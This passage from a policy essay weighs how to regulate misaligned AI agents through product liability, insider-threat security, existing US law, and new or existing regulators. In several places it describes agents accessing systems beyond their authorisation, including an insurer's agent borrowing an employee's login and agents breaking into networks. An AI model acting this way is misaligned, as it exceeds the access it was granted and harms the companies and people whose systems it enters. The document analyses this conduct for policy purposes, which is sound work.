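Under product law, a regulator or court can often deal with a dangerous product without working out why it is dangerous. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, made a similar argument at a September hearing on AI agents: "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He plans a bill to make companies liable for their agents' attacks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). In 2025, he and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defects.

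The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, courts must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

This approach works well for robot arms and toys but less well for agents. The EU's rules compensate individuals, not companies, so Hugging Face couldn't have used them against OpenAI. The July model also wasn't on sale, and the insurer's agent caused no damage that anyone could claim for.

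Courts would also need to decide how much misbehaviour makes an agent defective. Suppose the insurer's agent borrows a login in three tasks out of 1,000, and a competitor's equally useful agent does so in one. An American court could treat the competitor's agent as evidence that a safer design was possible. If every agent on the market did it equally often, the developer could argue that nobody knew how to build a safer one. A technical standard could settle the question with a maximum rate, but none exists yet.

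### Misalignment as an insider threat

Security teams already deal with employees who misuse their authorized access, and an AI agent can do the same kind of damage. The law professor Paul Ohm made a similar comparison between OpenAI's agents and employees committing a crime. According to Johnson, Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, argued in December that companies can't call their models too unpredictable to control if they leave gaps in their own systems.

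Frost has a good point, because many security measures work regardless of the agent's reasons. If the insurer had required a code from the employee's phone as well as her password, the agent couldn't have logged in. The joint guidance of May 2026 also treats agents much like staff, with their own identities and limited permissions.

But companies also control their staff through background checks and the threat of dismissal or prosecution, which do little to restrain software. The insurer's security team can block one route to the spreadsheet, but it can't retrain the model, which may find another route.

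An employee's bad habit usually affects one company, while a model's can affect every company that uses it. Suppose 5,000 companies use the same agent, and each catches it using someone else's login twice a year. Each security team might dismiss its two cases as oddities, although there would be 10,000 in total. Somebody has to collect the reports and make the developer fix the model, which is closer to a product regulator's job.

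### Whether existing law is enough

At the House hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute defended existing law and traced the incidents to human decisions. He considers the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices the main enforcement tool, as White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. But he said that if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes, they could face a new, clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks.

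A lawsuit in California will test part of this argument. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, according to Liu. It isn't asking for money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A win for the group would show that a court can restrict a developer's agents without a new AI law, but OpenAI might not know how to guarantee that its agents would obey the order.

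Criminal law is a weaker option because it requires intent. Hawley has suggested changing the federal hacking law to make developers criminally liable. Leonard Bailey, formerly of the Justice Department, told Johnson it was unclear whether a change would help, since such laws are meant to be technology-neutral. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

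Other witnesses at the December hearing thought existing law covered too little. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted mandatory testing before release, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that without the unfinished federal reporting rule, the government would see only a small part of what happens in private companies.

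The main weakness of Chilson's position is that existing law gives officials few ways to learn about warning signs that cause no harm. A negligence claim usually requires harm, and a deception case requires a misleading claim or omission. The insurer could sue if its agent destroyed the company's records, but it would have little reason to sue over a correct report. Existing law can still make developers pay for serious damage, and that prospect should make them more careful.

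### A separate body for AI

In 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an independent body that would license the most powerful AI models. This remains one of the clearest American proposals for a separate regulator. Most of the recent bills would instead give new powers to existing agencies, as the AI Kill Switch Act would to Homeland Security. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) asks Congress to examine the systemic failures behind recent incidents as a step towards regulation.

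The usual objection to a new agency is that it would add bureaucracy. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't fear agentic AI. Fear Congress doing nothing about it* opposes a "new alphabet agency" and calls for Congress to find out first what existing laws cover. But it also says that older laws won't automatically settle every question about AI agents.

Freeman and Rossi give a more specific reason for doubt. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security to combine work done by more than 40 agencies. Disputes over drug trafficking cases continued, and auditors warned that they could lead to duplicate investigations and endanger officers. A new AI regulator would have similar disputes. It would have to agree with the FDA on who checks medical AI, and with CISA on who responds when an AI agent breaks into a network.

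Europe's experience suggests a body's powers matter more than whether it is new. Spain's AESIA is new, but it enforces the same Article 15 as Germany's telecoms regulator and faces the same uncertainty about misalignment. The EU's AI Office can examine a frontier model for misalignment because the law gives it powers over such models and the code names the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute studies the same risk without such powers.

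In the United States, Congress could give CAISI powers like the AI Office's. This would be quicker than creating a new agency, since CAISI already has staff who test frontier models. But CAISI also promotes the use of American AI at home and abroad, so it would be regulating an industry it is meant to help. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict over nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate regulator.
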